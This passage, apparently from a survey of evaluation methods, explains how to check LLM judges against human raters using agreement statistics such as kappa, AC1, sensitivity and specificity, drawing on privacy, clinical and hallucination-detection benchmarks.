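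Both measures suggested that masking made little difference to what a reader could learn. From these measures alone, the researchers would have concluded that their filter hid identifiers but left the underlying facts largely exposed.

One author then answered the same question for 102 items, 17 per condition, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which method had produced the text. Without masking, all 17 facts were inferable. With four of the masking methods, only 4 to 9 of the 17 were (24% to 53%). The overall total implies that the fifth method left 16 of 17 inferable, so the human labels reversed the conclusion for most methods but not all.

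The judge agreed with the author on 58.8% of items, a kappa of 0.087, which is barely better than chance. It labelled 81.4% of the facts inferable, while the author labelled 57.8% inferable. Agreement was slightly higher for the word count, with a kappa of 0.25. Because both measures gave high scores to nearly everything, they appeared to confirm each other.

An author's own labels are open to suspicion, especially when they favor the author's system, so two outside readers checked them. One reviewed the first 96 and changed four. The other labelled all 102 without seeing any earlier answers and agreed with the author at a kappa of 0.739. The judge's kappa with this second reader was only 0.12, so its poor agreement with the author was not due to one person's unusual reading.

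Ma and colleagues also tried three other judges on the same texts, with the same prompt:

| Rater | Kappa with the author's labels | Facts called inferable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.22 | 15% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion (the main judge) | 0.09 | 81% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.14 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.49 | 37% |
| Outside reader | 0.74 | 57% |

The largest model was much better than the rest, but it called too few facts inferable, whereas the main judge called too many. A researcher who picked one of these judges without checking it against human raters could have reported almost any rate from 15% to 86%. All four are open-weight models well behind the best of late 2026, so the results show that a judge can fail badly at this task, but not how a current frontier model would do.

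Whether a fact is "inferable" also depends on the information the reader already has. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues removed one value, such as a name or an amount, from a sensitive fact and had a model read the masked text and choose the missing value from four options. For the masking method that left the fewest identifiers in place, the model chose correctly 64% of the time even when the value no longer appeared in the text, compared with 25% for guessing. The author had judged only 6 of 17 facts inferable with the same masking method. These results are compatible because choosing from a shortlist is easier than working out a fact unaided. But a judge asked only whether "someone" could infer a fact has to decide how much that person knows.

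### Does agreement depend on how openly the agent leaks?

These studies suggest that judges agree well with people when the agent states a protected item from a list, and less well when a reader has to infer the item. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.89 on tasks where the grader could usually point to the leaked words, but 0.09 on texts where those words were often missing.

However, the comparison changes the judge as well as the task, and GPT-5.4 is a far stronger model than Gemma 2. PrivacyLens' own judge shows how unreliable a judge can be. Ma and colleagues drew 120 of its verdicts and had two outside readers answer the same questions independently. Each question was about one listed fact and one message, which should have made it easy to answer. The readers agreed on 115 of the 120, with a kappa of 0.917. The judge's kappa with them was only about 0.51, and its answer differed from theirs on 27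 of the 115 items where they agreed.

Since people found these questions easy, the most likely cause of the errors is the judge, a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters. A list of protected items evidently does not make up for a weak judge. The 27 errors do not give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample between "leaked" and "not leaked" verdicts, while the judge had flagged only 18.9% of facts overall. The readers disagreed on five items, all from conditions in which a model had reworded the text or a filter had put placeholders in it.

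A better test would keep the judges and the list the same and vary only how openly the agent discloses things. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes close. It turned 389 PrivacyLens scenarios into tasks with working email and chat software, and counted a leak when at least two of three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) found one. In some runs, a second AI system checked each outgoing message and could replace specific details with more general ones. Agreement between the judges was 0.82 to 0.87 (kappa) in the easier conditions. It fell to 0.61 to 0.71 with the most effective version of the checker, which generalized about half of the items it examined.

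Kappa may have dropped because vaguer disclosures are harder to judge. But the checker also cut the average leak rate from 46.8% to 17.8%, and kappa can fall when one label becomes rarer, even if the judges are no less accurate. Kappa here also measures agreement only between models. Wang and Zhang had not yet compared the verdicts with human labels, and they acknowledge that three judges following the same rubric could share its bias.

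The semantic judge in *Facts Without Rules* looks like an exception, because Wang and colleagues designed it to catch paraphrases and disclosures by category. They tuned it on messages that two authors had labelled by hand, then fixed its threshold before looking at the later experiments. On messages written after only a vague warning, it found 97.8% of the leaks by GPT-5-mini and 94.9% of those by DeepSeek-R1-32B, and more than 97% of its flags were correct. A judge can therefore detect indirect disclosures when researchers define the categories and calibrate it on similar cases.

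This test was better at revealing misses than false alarms. By the paper's count, 44 of GPT-5-mini's 48 messages in this setting leaked, as did 38 of DeepSeek's 48. A judge that flagged every message would have found all the leaks, and its flags would have been correct 92% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 79% for DeepSeek. The actual judge did better, but it could have raised a false alarm on only 4 messages from GPT-5-mini and 10 from DeepSeek.

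The same judge was less reliable once the obvious disclosures were gone. In another experiment, a program deleted the forbidden phrases from the summaries before the next agent saw them. The phrase search then found no leaks in 288 messages from each model, but the semantic judge still flagged 31 messages from GPT-5-mini (10.8%) and 39 from DeepSeek (13.5%). Wang and colleagues found that it was flagging too much general language about sensitive subjects, so they relied on human readers for this experiment instead.

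Two people from outside Wang and colleagues' team also had trouble identifying leaks. In a balanced sample of 130 messages, they agreed that 10 (7.7%) contained a leak but disagreed about 27 others, with a kappa of only 0.39. The team treats the 10 as a minimum and leaves the disputed messages unresolved.

Low agreement between judges and people has different causes in different studies. In *BodhiPromptShield*, people rated the masked texts fairly consistently, but the judges failed to match them. In *Facts Without Rules*, it was often unclear whether naming a sensitive subject gave the secret away, and no judge could have matched both readers when they disagreed. A more precise rule for when naming the subject counts as a leak might help there.

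For the hospital patient, this means checking the judge separately on each degree of disclosure the researchers intend to count as a leak. A high kappa on replies like "There's a clot in my lung" is little evidence that the judge will detect a mention of blood thinners.

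## Measuring agreement between a judge and human raters

When human raters and a judge model have labelled the same turns, four counts describe how well they agree. Suppose a researcher draws 200 turns at random from a support bot's conversations. The human raters find a factual conflict in 10 of them, and the judge flags 12, including six of those 10.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
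| Humans find a conflict | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Humans find none | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The judge and the humans agree on 190 of the 200 turns, a raw agreement of 95%. But the judge missed four of the ten conflicts, so its sensitivity is only 60%, and half of its flags are wrong. Its specificity is 96.8% (184 of 190). Nearly all of the agreement comes from the 184 clean turns that the judge passed, and even a careless judge would have passed most of those.

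### Allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, named after the statisticians Jacob Cohen and Kilem Gwet, both subtract the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. They use the same formula:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Setting E to zero gives the raw agreement. The two measures differ only in how they calculate E.

For kappa, E is the share of turns on which two raters would agree if each flagged turns at random, as often as the real rater does. If the humans flag a share h of the turns and the judge flags a share j, then E = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j). In the example, that is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94, or 0.896. Chance agreement is this high because both raters would pass nearly every turn. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.52.

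AC1 instead assumes that raters know the answer for most items and guess on the rest, choosing each label half the time. Gwet estimates the share of guesses from how evenly the two labels occur, using the formula 4 × m × (1 − m), where m is the average of h and j. Half of the guesses agree by luck, so E = 2 × m × (1 − m). Here m is 0.055, E is 0.104 and AC1 is 0.94.

Neither picture realistically describes how a language model grades a transcript. AC1's is especially doubtful for rare faults because it treats a label's rarity as a sign that raters seldom guess. A judge could be guessing on every difficult turn in a sample where most turns are easy.

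The choice between the two measures matters only when the labels are unbalanced. If half of the turns contained conflicts and the judge flagged half, E would be 0.5 for both measures, and raw agreement of 95% would give 0.90 on either one.

### The dispute over rare labels

Kappa's critics see that drop from 0.90 to 0.52 as a defect, arguing that a good judge gets a low score merely because faults are rare. The judge in the earlier example of 1,000 patient replies had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. With those rates unchanged, its kappa is 0.85 if half of the replies are conflicts, 0.40 if 2% are, and 0.25 if 1% are.

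Kappa's defenders answer that raw agreement gives a high score to a judge that does nothing. On the 200 turns, a judge that never flags anything would compare with the real one as follows:

| | The judge above | A judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 0% |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 100% |

AC1 actually puts the useless judge slightly ahead.

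Both sides are right, and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately addresses both concerns. A judge that flags nothing has a sensitivity of zero, however rare the faults are. A judge that catches 90% of conflicts and passes 95% of clean turns will still do so when conflicts become rarer, as long as they are about as hard to spot.

The critics' comparison is also less damaging than it looks, because it holds raw agreement at 95% while the prevalence changes. With its sensitivity of 60%, the judge in the 200-turn example would agree with the humans on only about 78% of turns in a balanced sample, for a kappa of 0.57. So its kappa of 0.52 mostly reflected how many conflicts it missed. Rarity lowers kappa much more when a judge catches most conflicts but raises some false alarms, because the false alarms outnumber the real conflicts as conflicts become rarer.

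*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Its researchers preferred kappa to F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, because they expected most judgments to be negative. When a fault is rare, the choice makes little difference, because kappa approaches F1 as the number of clean items grows. In the 200-turn example, F1 is 0.55.

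The study's separate figures for each criterion are more useful. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but kappas for single criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The simplest way to report such figures is to print all four counts for each criterion, so readers can calculate any of these measures.

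### Agreement figures in practice

Raw agreement is still often the main figure reported for judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared it with kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, people and judges choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie. GPT-4o matched the human choice 83.2% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.451, and GPT-4.1 had almost identical figures. Across all 21 judges, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement.

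Chance agreement alone cannot explain the gap between 83.2% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.451. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would give a kappa of about 0.75. A kappa of 0.451 would require chance agreement of about 69%. The likely explanation is that their raw-agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The two figures would then cover different sets of items, and kappa would be lower because ties are hard for a judge to match.

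They also attribute the wide gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement. In fact, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are equally common. Their results on RewardBench illustrate this. Each item in that benchmark has two answers, and the better one is equally likely to come first or second. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on 95.6% of the items and had a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.90 in the balanced example above.

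An earlier way of loading RewardBench always put the better answer first, so every correct label was the same and kappa was exactly zero for every judge, however accurate. A validation sample in which people found no conflicts has the same problem. Reordering the answers can't fix that sample, so someone has to find conflicts to add to it.

Norman and colleagues' results also show that a judge's agreement figure from one task may not hold on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer. A judge's agreement with itself is not a substitute for its agreement with people either. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the same JudgeBench items, but its kappa with the correct labels was 0.289.

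Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, had to interpret a real case of high raw agreement with low kappa. They tested chatbots that give emotional support over many sessions, and GPT-4o rated the conversations from 1 to 5. To check it, people rated a sample of 30 dialogue examples from two versions of one chatbot. One version read the user's whole history and the other retrieved only the most relevant sessions:

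| Version | Exact agreement with GPT-4o | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70% | 0.57 |
| Retrieved sessions | 86.7% | 0.19 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 where the human gave a 5. GPT-4o's raw agreement with human raters was higher for the retrieval version, but its kappa was much lower.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa of 0.19 to human ratings that bunched at the top of the scale. That is plausible, since GPT-4o's own ratings of this version averaged 4.90 across the benchmark. They also conclude from the 86.7% agreement that the judge captures meaningful distinctions, which is harder to accept. When almost every conversation gets the same score, the sample has very few distinctions to capture, and a judge that gave every conversation a 5 might have agreed with people about as often. Both figures are therefore poor evidence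 of how good a judge GPT-4o is.

A judge can also closely match the human average while disagreeing about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents JAMN Bot, which answers students' questions about postponing an exam from a set of policy documents. Three people and a judge, GPT-5.4, scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning how well the documents supported them. The human mean was 1.632 and the judge's was 1.667, but the weighted kappa was only 0.40. The judge's score exactly matched the human consensus on 28 of 39 answers.

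Over 39 answers, a difference of 0.035 adds up to little more than one point. The 11 disagreements must therefore have gone in both directions and nearly cancelled out. That may be good enough for a researcher who only wants the bot's average score, though the errors might not cancel for the next bot. The cancellation doesn't help someone who wants to know which answers lack support.

### How much agreement is possible?

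Human raters also disagree with one another, so a judge's kappa is hard to interpret without the kappa between people on the same items. In the JAMN Bot study, pairs of human raters had an average weighted kappa of 0.87 for groundedness, and the judge's 0.40 fell well short of that. Agreement was lower for correctness, which the raters scored against a written reference answer. Pairs of people averaged 0.60, and the judge's kappa with their consensus was 0.14.

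A judge can exceed the rate at which human raters agree with each other, though researchers often call that rate a ceiling. If three raters each label 90% of turns correctly and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82% of the turns. A perfect judge would agree with each rater on 90%, and with their majority vote on about 97%, because the vote removes many individual mistakes. A judge that agrees with the majority more often than two people agree with each other therefore isn't necessarily better than a person, since part of its advantage comes from being compared with a more accurate label.

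The human figure also changes with the sample. Farinas and colleagues had the same three people score answers from a second version of the bot, which ran the same language model at full numerical precision on a different service. On Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, human agreement on groundedness had been 0.894 for the original version. They report 0.661 for the second. The judge's kappa barely moved, from 0.400 to 0.389, so it came closer to the human level without improving at all. (On the verbal scale they use, that tiny change takes the judge from "moderate" to "fair" agreement.)

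### Small samples and rare conflicts

The judge in the 200-turn example caught six of ten conflicts. Ten conflicts are too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 83%. Even if the judge had caught all ten, the interval would have extended down to 72%. The interval for specificity is much narrower, about 93% to 99%, because it is based on 190 turns.

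The small check of two judges in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* had the same limitation. GPT-5 rejected one of the eight faulty items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected six, but the intervals for these rejection rates overlap, at 2% to 47% for GPT-5 and 41% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using several turns from the same conversation adds uncertainty, because a judge that misreads one line of a patient's record may repeat the mistake in several turns. Resampling whole conversations instead of single turns accounts for this.

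A researcher needs roughly 100 conflicts to narrow the interval for a sensitivity of 60% to about ten points either way. If 5% of turns contain a conflict, finding that many requires labelling about 2,000 randomly drawn turns. Oversampling turns that are more likely to contain conflicts greatly reduces the number to label.

Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 turns, flagging 600 and passing 9,400, and people label 200 turns from each group. They find conflicts in 100 of the flagged turns and 4 of the passed turns. Each labelled flagged turn represents 3 turns in the full set, and each labelled passed turn represents 47, so we estimate that the judge caught about 300 conflicts and missed 188, a sensitivity of 61%. Using the raw counts would give 100 of 104, or 96%, which is much too high because it ignores this weighting.

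The weighting removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on those four misses. If the raters had found two, the estimate would have been 76%, and with eight it would have been 44%. Oversampling flagged turns is therefore a good way to estimate how many flags are correct, but not how many conflicts the judge misses. To estimate missed conflicts well, people need to label more of the passed turns that look suspicious for some other reason, such as a flag from a different judge, and again weight each group by its size.

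Researchers can also plant conflicts by editing clean replies, for example by changing the mother's age at her heart attack from 56 to 65. This produces as many conflicts as they want, with known answers. However, an edited number may be easier to catch than the contradictions agents produce on their own, so the judge may be less sensitive to those than to planted conflicts.

### The alternative annotator test

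None of these figures settles how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace that question with one that has a yes-or-no answer: is the judge at least as good a choice as recruiting another person? Their test needs at least three human raters and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater and keep the others' labels as the standard.
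2. On each item, see whether the judge or the left-out rater agrees with more of the others. If they do equally well, both get credit.
3. Calculate the share of items on which each did at least as well as the other. The judge beats the rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
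4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Leaving out one rater at a time allows a fair comparison between the judge and that rater, since neither contributed to the standard. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt.

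When conflicts are rare, though, the basic version has the same weakness as raw agreement. If 5% of turns contain a conflict, a judge that never flags one ties with the left-out rater on nearly all the other turns. It can fall behind the rater by only about five percentage points, which is within even the smallest recommended allowance, so it passes the test.

Human raters gave 89% of a set of machine-written summaries the top score for consistency. The only model to pass on that criterion was a small Mistral model, which also gave mostly top scores. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Across all four criteria in the dataset, the Mistral model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores.

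Calderon and colleagues correct for label imbalance by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In a sample with 5% conflicts, each conflict counts 20 times and each clean turn about once, so the two groups have equal influence. A judge that passes everything would then do badly. The weighting also reduces precision. By their formula, 200 turns with 10 conflicts give only as much precision as about 38 equally weighted turns, so the suggested 50 to 100 items are too few for a fault this rare.

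*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor based on chance-corrected agreement. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the judge's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by clearly less than 10%. Different people can label different items, which suits long transcripts that few raters can finish. A judge that marked every item as free of conflicts would lower alpha, so it should fail the test wherever people agree well about the conflicts.

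Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. One image dataset had known correct labels, so they could check the test itself. Of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The researchers find that about 100 items are often enough, but tasks with only two labels, such as conflict or no conflict, need more.

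By this standard, the judge in the JAMN Bot study would almost certainly fail on groundedness. The three human raters had an alpha of 0.894, so the judge could lower the panel's agreement by only about 0.01 and still pass. Its kappa with the raters was 0.40, so adding it would lower agreement by much more.

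## How reliable the human labels are

Suppose the simulated hospital patient says "Mum was about sixty when she had her heart attack", and her record gives the age as 56. If a judge flags the reply as a factual conflict but all three human raters pass it, the flag counts as a false alarm in the validation sample.

But the raters may have chosen the same label for different reasons. The first may have missed the age in the record. The second may have noticed it but read the instructions as allowing approximate figures. The third may have agreed that the reply contradicts the record but thought four years would make no difference to the doctor. Each reason has a different implication for how to assess the judge that disagreed with them.

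### Why raters disagree

If the raters missed a detail that the judge flagged, the majority label is wrong and the judge's flag should count as correct. Someone can usually settle this easily by pointing to the line in the record. Adding raters helps only if some of them notice that line.

If raters read the rubric differently, none of them has made a mistake, and a majority vote shows only which reading was more common. In Shin and colleagues' study, for example, one of the three psychologists objected to denials of unlisted symptoms and the other two did not. A model judge that disagrees with the majority for this reason is applying a different standard, and the remedy is to rewrite its prompt or the human instructions until the two match.

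*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators looked for false statements. One prompt told the judge to count anything missing from a short reference answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. A second prompt told it to count only contradictions and false claims, as the annotators did. The second prompt improved agreement with the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model, and false alarms made up a smaller share of the remaining errors. Using a more capable judge did not reliably solve the problem. The two annotators worked from the same instructions and agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

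Raters who differ over severity see the same fault but disagree about whether it is bad enough to report. In these cases, a judge that flags more faults than the majority of raters may just have a lower threshold. A factual-conflict rate includes minor conflicts, so the rater who dismissed the four-year error should have flagged it.

### Physicians who saw the flaw but thought it minor

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear case of disagreement over severity. It tested language models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients. For each claim the models made, a judge (Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters) decided whether the discharge note supported it, contradicted it or left it open, and then rated the claim's clinical merit as appropriate, questionable or harmful.

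Three physicians labelled 80 of these claims without seeing the judge's answers. By majority, they agreed with only 17 of the judge's 35 "harmful" labels. Their comments on the other 18 claims show that they often noticed the same flaw but considered it suboptimal rather than dangerous. One wrote that a drug "probably should be PO medication", meaning taken by mouth. Flags like this point to a real flaw but inflate the count of harmful claims.

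The physicians also agreed with one another more about what the note supported (a kappa of 0.67) than about clinical merit (0.59). Agreement between the judge and the physicians was lower on both, at 0.57 and 0.41. The kappas for clinical merit are weighted, which usually raises them, so the real gap between the two questions is probably wider.

The physicians rated as harmful 4 of the 30 claims that the judge had approved. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge over-calls harm more often than it misses it, so their published harm rates are more likely too high than too low. The judge did over-call harm more often in the 80-claim sample, but they had deliberately included many claims it had flagged. In the full benchmark, the judge found that even the worst model introduced harmful claims of its own only about 3% of the time. If 4 in 30 were typical of the claims the judge approved,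 missed harms would far outnumber false alarms and the published rates would be too low, but 30 claims are too few to tell whether it is.

### Planted errors in a patient simulator

Planting errors for raters to find is the most direct way to measure how much they miss. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* before relying on their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, to label the 8,210 concepts described earlier. Two annotators, a psychology graduate and a registered nurse, independently labelled 1,786 medical concepts in 100 conversations as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported. They then settled their disagreements to produce a final set of labels.

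The simulator made few mistakes, so the annotators could have agreed almost perfectly by calling everything accurate. The researchers therefore altered 292 of the concepts. A program replaced each one with a term from standard medical vocabularies that was close in meaning but clinically different, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension" or mild depression for moderate. The simulated patient then expressed the altered fact in its own words.

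| Cohen's kappa | All 1,786 concepts | The 292 altered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Between humans and the judge | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Across all the concepts, the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Its kappa against each annotator alone was 0.70 to 0.71, and the difference from the 0.73 between annotators was not statistically significant. The judge's higher score of 0.78 appears to come from comparing it with the final, settled labels, so it doesn't show that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

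Shawon and colleagues attribute the low agreement on altered concepts partly to the difficulty of the task, and warn that similar errors could go unnoticed in real use. The warning is reasonable, but kappa understates how well the annotators did. Nearly all the altered concepts should be labelled "inaccurate", so two people who each caught 95% of the alterations would have a kappa around zero if their misses were unrelated.

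The F1 scores that the researchers report for each label imply that both annotators called about 195 of the 292 altered concepts inaccurate, that they disagreed on about 69, and that both accepted the remaining 28. An annotator therefore caught nearly 80% of the alterations on average. The same calculation gives an average of about 83% across the judge and the settled labels, so the judge was probably not much worse than people at catching alterations.

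The 28 alterations that both annotators accepted are the most worrying. If the annotators had missed alterations independently, they would both have missed only about 13, so they tended to miss the same ones. In an ordinary validation sample, where nobody knows the right answers in advance, their agreement would make these 28 labels look reliable, and a judge that correctly flagged the alterations would be scored as wrong.

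Some of these may not have been oversights, because the instructions allowed everyday wording that kept the core clinical meaning. A patient who says "my pressure's a bit high" could be describing hypertension or prehypertension. The researchers knew which facts they had altered, but not whether each alteration was still recognizable in what the patient said.

The human annotators did better than the judge at spotting invented details, such as a stray mention of ibuprofen. They found 109 of these, and the judge found 76. The annotators' F1 score with each other was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the judge against the settled labels.

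### Label errors in long documents

Details are easier to miss in a long source. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about reference texts. The texts average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark that makes no relevant claim).

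After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been 92% or more, which suggests that some passages misled both. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters after correcting for chance, was 0.46. In response, the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence in one round and removed the weakest annotators before the next.

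Some errors probably came from the rubric rather than the length. The annotators' guidelines include an example in which an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the source article never mentions his job title. The correct label is "not mentioned", even though the claim is true. An annotator who knows the film industry could easily mark it as supported.

Chen and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect a judge's measured accuracy. Against their best labels, a judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 74.9% accurate. Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered this to 66.4%, but replacing 15% with wrong labels from real annotators lowered it only to between 70.7% and 72.4%. They suggest that human errors fall mostly on hard items, which the judge often gets wrong too. When the judge makes the same mistake as the annotator, its answer counts as correct, which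 partly offsets the correct answers that other wrong labels count as errors.

Labels from another model can distort the result much more. A judge with three worked examples in its prompt was 73.8% accurate against the best labels. It scored 93.0% against labels that a language model had produced using the basic prompt, because the two graders made many of the same mistakes.

### When people see the model's answer first

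Checking a model's answer is often quicker than labelling from scratch, but a person who has seen the answer is no longer an independent rater. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, for which the US standards agency NIST supplies trained assessors. The 45 submissions contained answers to questions, with citations, and the assessors judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

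On some topics they saw only the sentence and the passage. On others they also saw GPT-4o's label, which they could keep or change:

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published totals | 0.33 | 0.57 |

One explanation for the rise is *correction*. An assessor who has skimmed the passage sees an unexpected label, rereads the passage and finds the sentence they missed. Thakur and colleagues found careless mistakes of this kind. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the passage gave both ages as 19, but the assessor chose "no support".

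The other explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen. Anchored assessors would accept some of GPT-4o's mistakes that they would not have made themselves, so agreement would rise without the labels improving.

The detailed results are consistent with assessors anchoring on GPT-4o's label in unclear cases, but don't prove it. Assessors chose "partial support" about equally often whether or not they could see GPT-4o's label. GPT-4o had given the same label to 49% of those items when assessors worked from scratch, and to 72% when they could see its label. The sharpest disagreements, where GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support, stayed at about 6% of all labels. Assessors still overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was plainly wrong, but moved closer to its label when the right answer was debatable. Because GPT-4o gave no reasons,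 its label could prompt a second look but couldn't direct assessors to the relevant line.

The two conditions also covered different topics, and the 14 edited ones may have been easier. A cleaner experiment would have assessors label the same items with or without a suggestion, assigned at random, and would make some suggestions deliberately wrong. Assessors would be showing anchoring if they accepted a wrong suggestion more often than they made the same mistake unaided.

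In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave their human adjudicators much more information. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older collections, QAGS-C and SummEval, for statements the source article did not support. Two team members then reviewed 141 summaries on which the two models and the original human label did not all agree. The reviewers could see the original label, both models' reasons and the exact phrase each model objected to.

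According to the published counts, the final labels agreed with 72 of the 78 disputed flags, but with only 28 of the 63 disputed cases in which a model had cleared a summary that others considered faulty. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

The adjudicators did not always agree with the models' labels, but in 107 of the 141 cases they upheld the claim of an error, whether it came from a model or from the original annotators. The original annotators may have missed real errors that the models flagged. A quoted phrase with a confident explanation may also make a trivial discrepancy look like an error. The adjudicators used their own definitions of hallucination, so a change of label could also reflect a different reading of the rubric.

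Another weakness is that the procedure allowed the models' own verdicts to count towards the labels used to grade them, which it should not have done. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority of five votes: theirs, the original label and the two models' verdicts. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their verdict became the final label. This could have happened in at most 22 of the 141 cases.

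### Can a judge be more accurate than its human reference?

Researchers have argued since at least 2023 that the model judge is sometimes right when human raters are wrong. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and paid crowdworkers whether each of 100 chatbot answers contained a factual error. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on 61 answers. The researchers carefully relabelled 30 of the disputed answers and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

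Thakur and colleagues took 537 TREC items with disputed labels and had a new person judge them from scratch. The new label matched GPT-4o's 51% to 52% of the time and the original assessor's 31% to 37% of the time. In the remaining cases, it matched neither.

Rechecking only the disputed items is enough to show which of two graders is more accurate. When the graders give the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so those items don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the 2023 study, 39% of the answers were in dispute, and GPT-4's label was judged correct in 77% of those checked, which puts it about 21 percentage points ahead of the crowdworkers in accuracy. For the TREC labels made from scratch, a rough version of this calculation puts GPT-4o about 9 points ahead.

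The result then depends on who settles the disputes. In the 2023 study, the researchers settled them, and GPT-4 was compared with crowdworkers who were short of time. The task was also to find errors about the world, where GPT-4's general knowledge was a large advantage. That knowledge would matter much less when checking a patient's statements against her record.

The TREC follow-up relied on one new person, who may have had a different idea of what "support" means. On the disputed items, that person chose "full support" half the time, while the original assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time. GPT-4o chose "partial support" most often, about half the time. Because the new person and GPT-4o were both more lenient than the assessors, they would have agreed with each other more often than with the assessors even if neither had read the passages more carefully. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o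 even more strongly, but two models can easily share a bias, as they did on TRIVIA+.

Other evidence favors the human labels. When Ma and colleagues' judge disagreed with a human reader about what masked text revealed, a second, independent reader mostly agreed with the first reader. A judge's advantage over people on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will have an advantage on another, especially if the people were hurried crowdworkers on the first task and specialists on the second.

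A convincing study would start with a rubric that settles questions such as rounding and severity in advance, so that the remaining disputes are mostly about missed details. New experts would then recheck every dispute without knowing which label came from the judge. They would see either no explanations or equally detailed ones for both sides. They would also recheck a random sample of the items on which the judge and the original raters agreed, since both may have made the same errors. Planted conflicts would separately test the experts' own accuracy.

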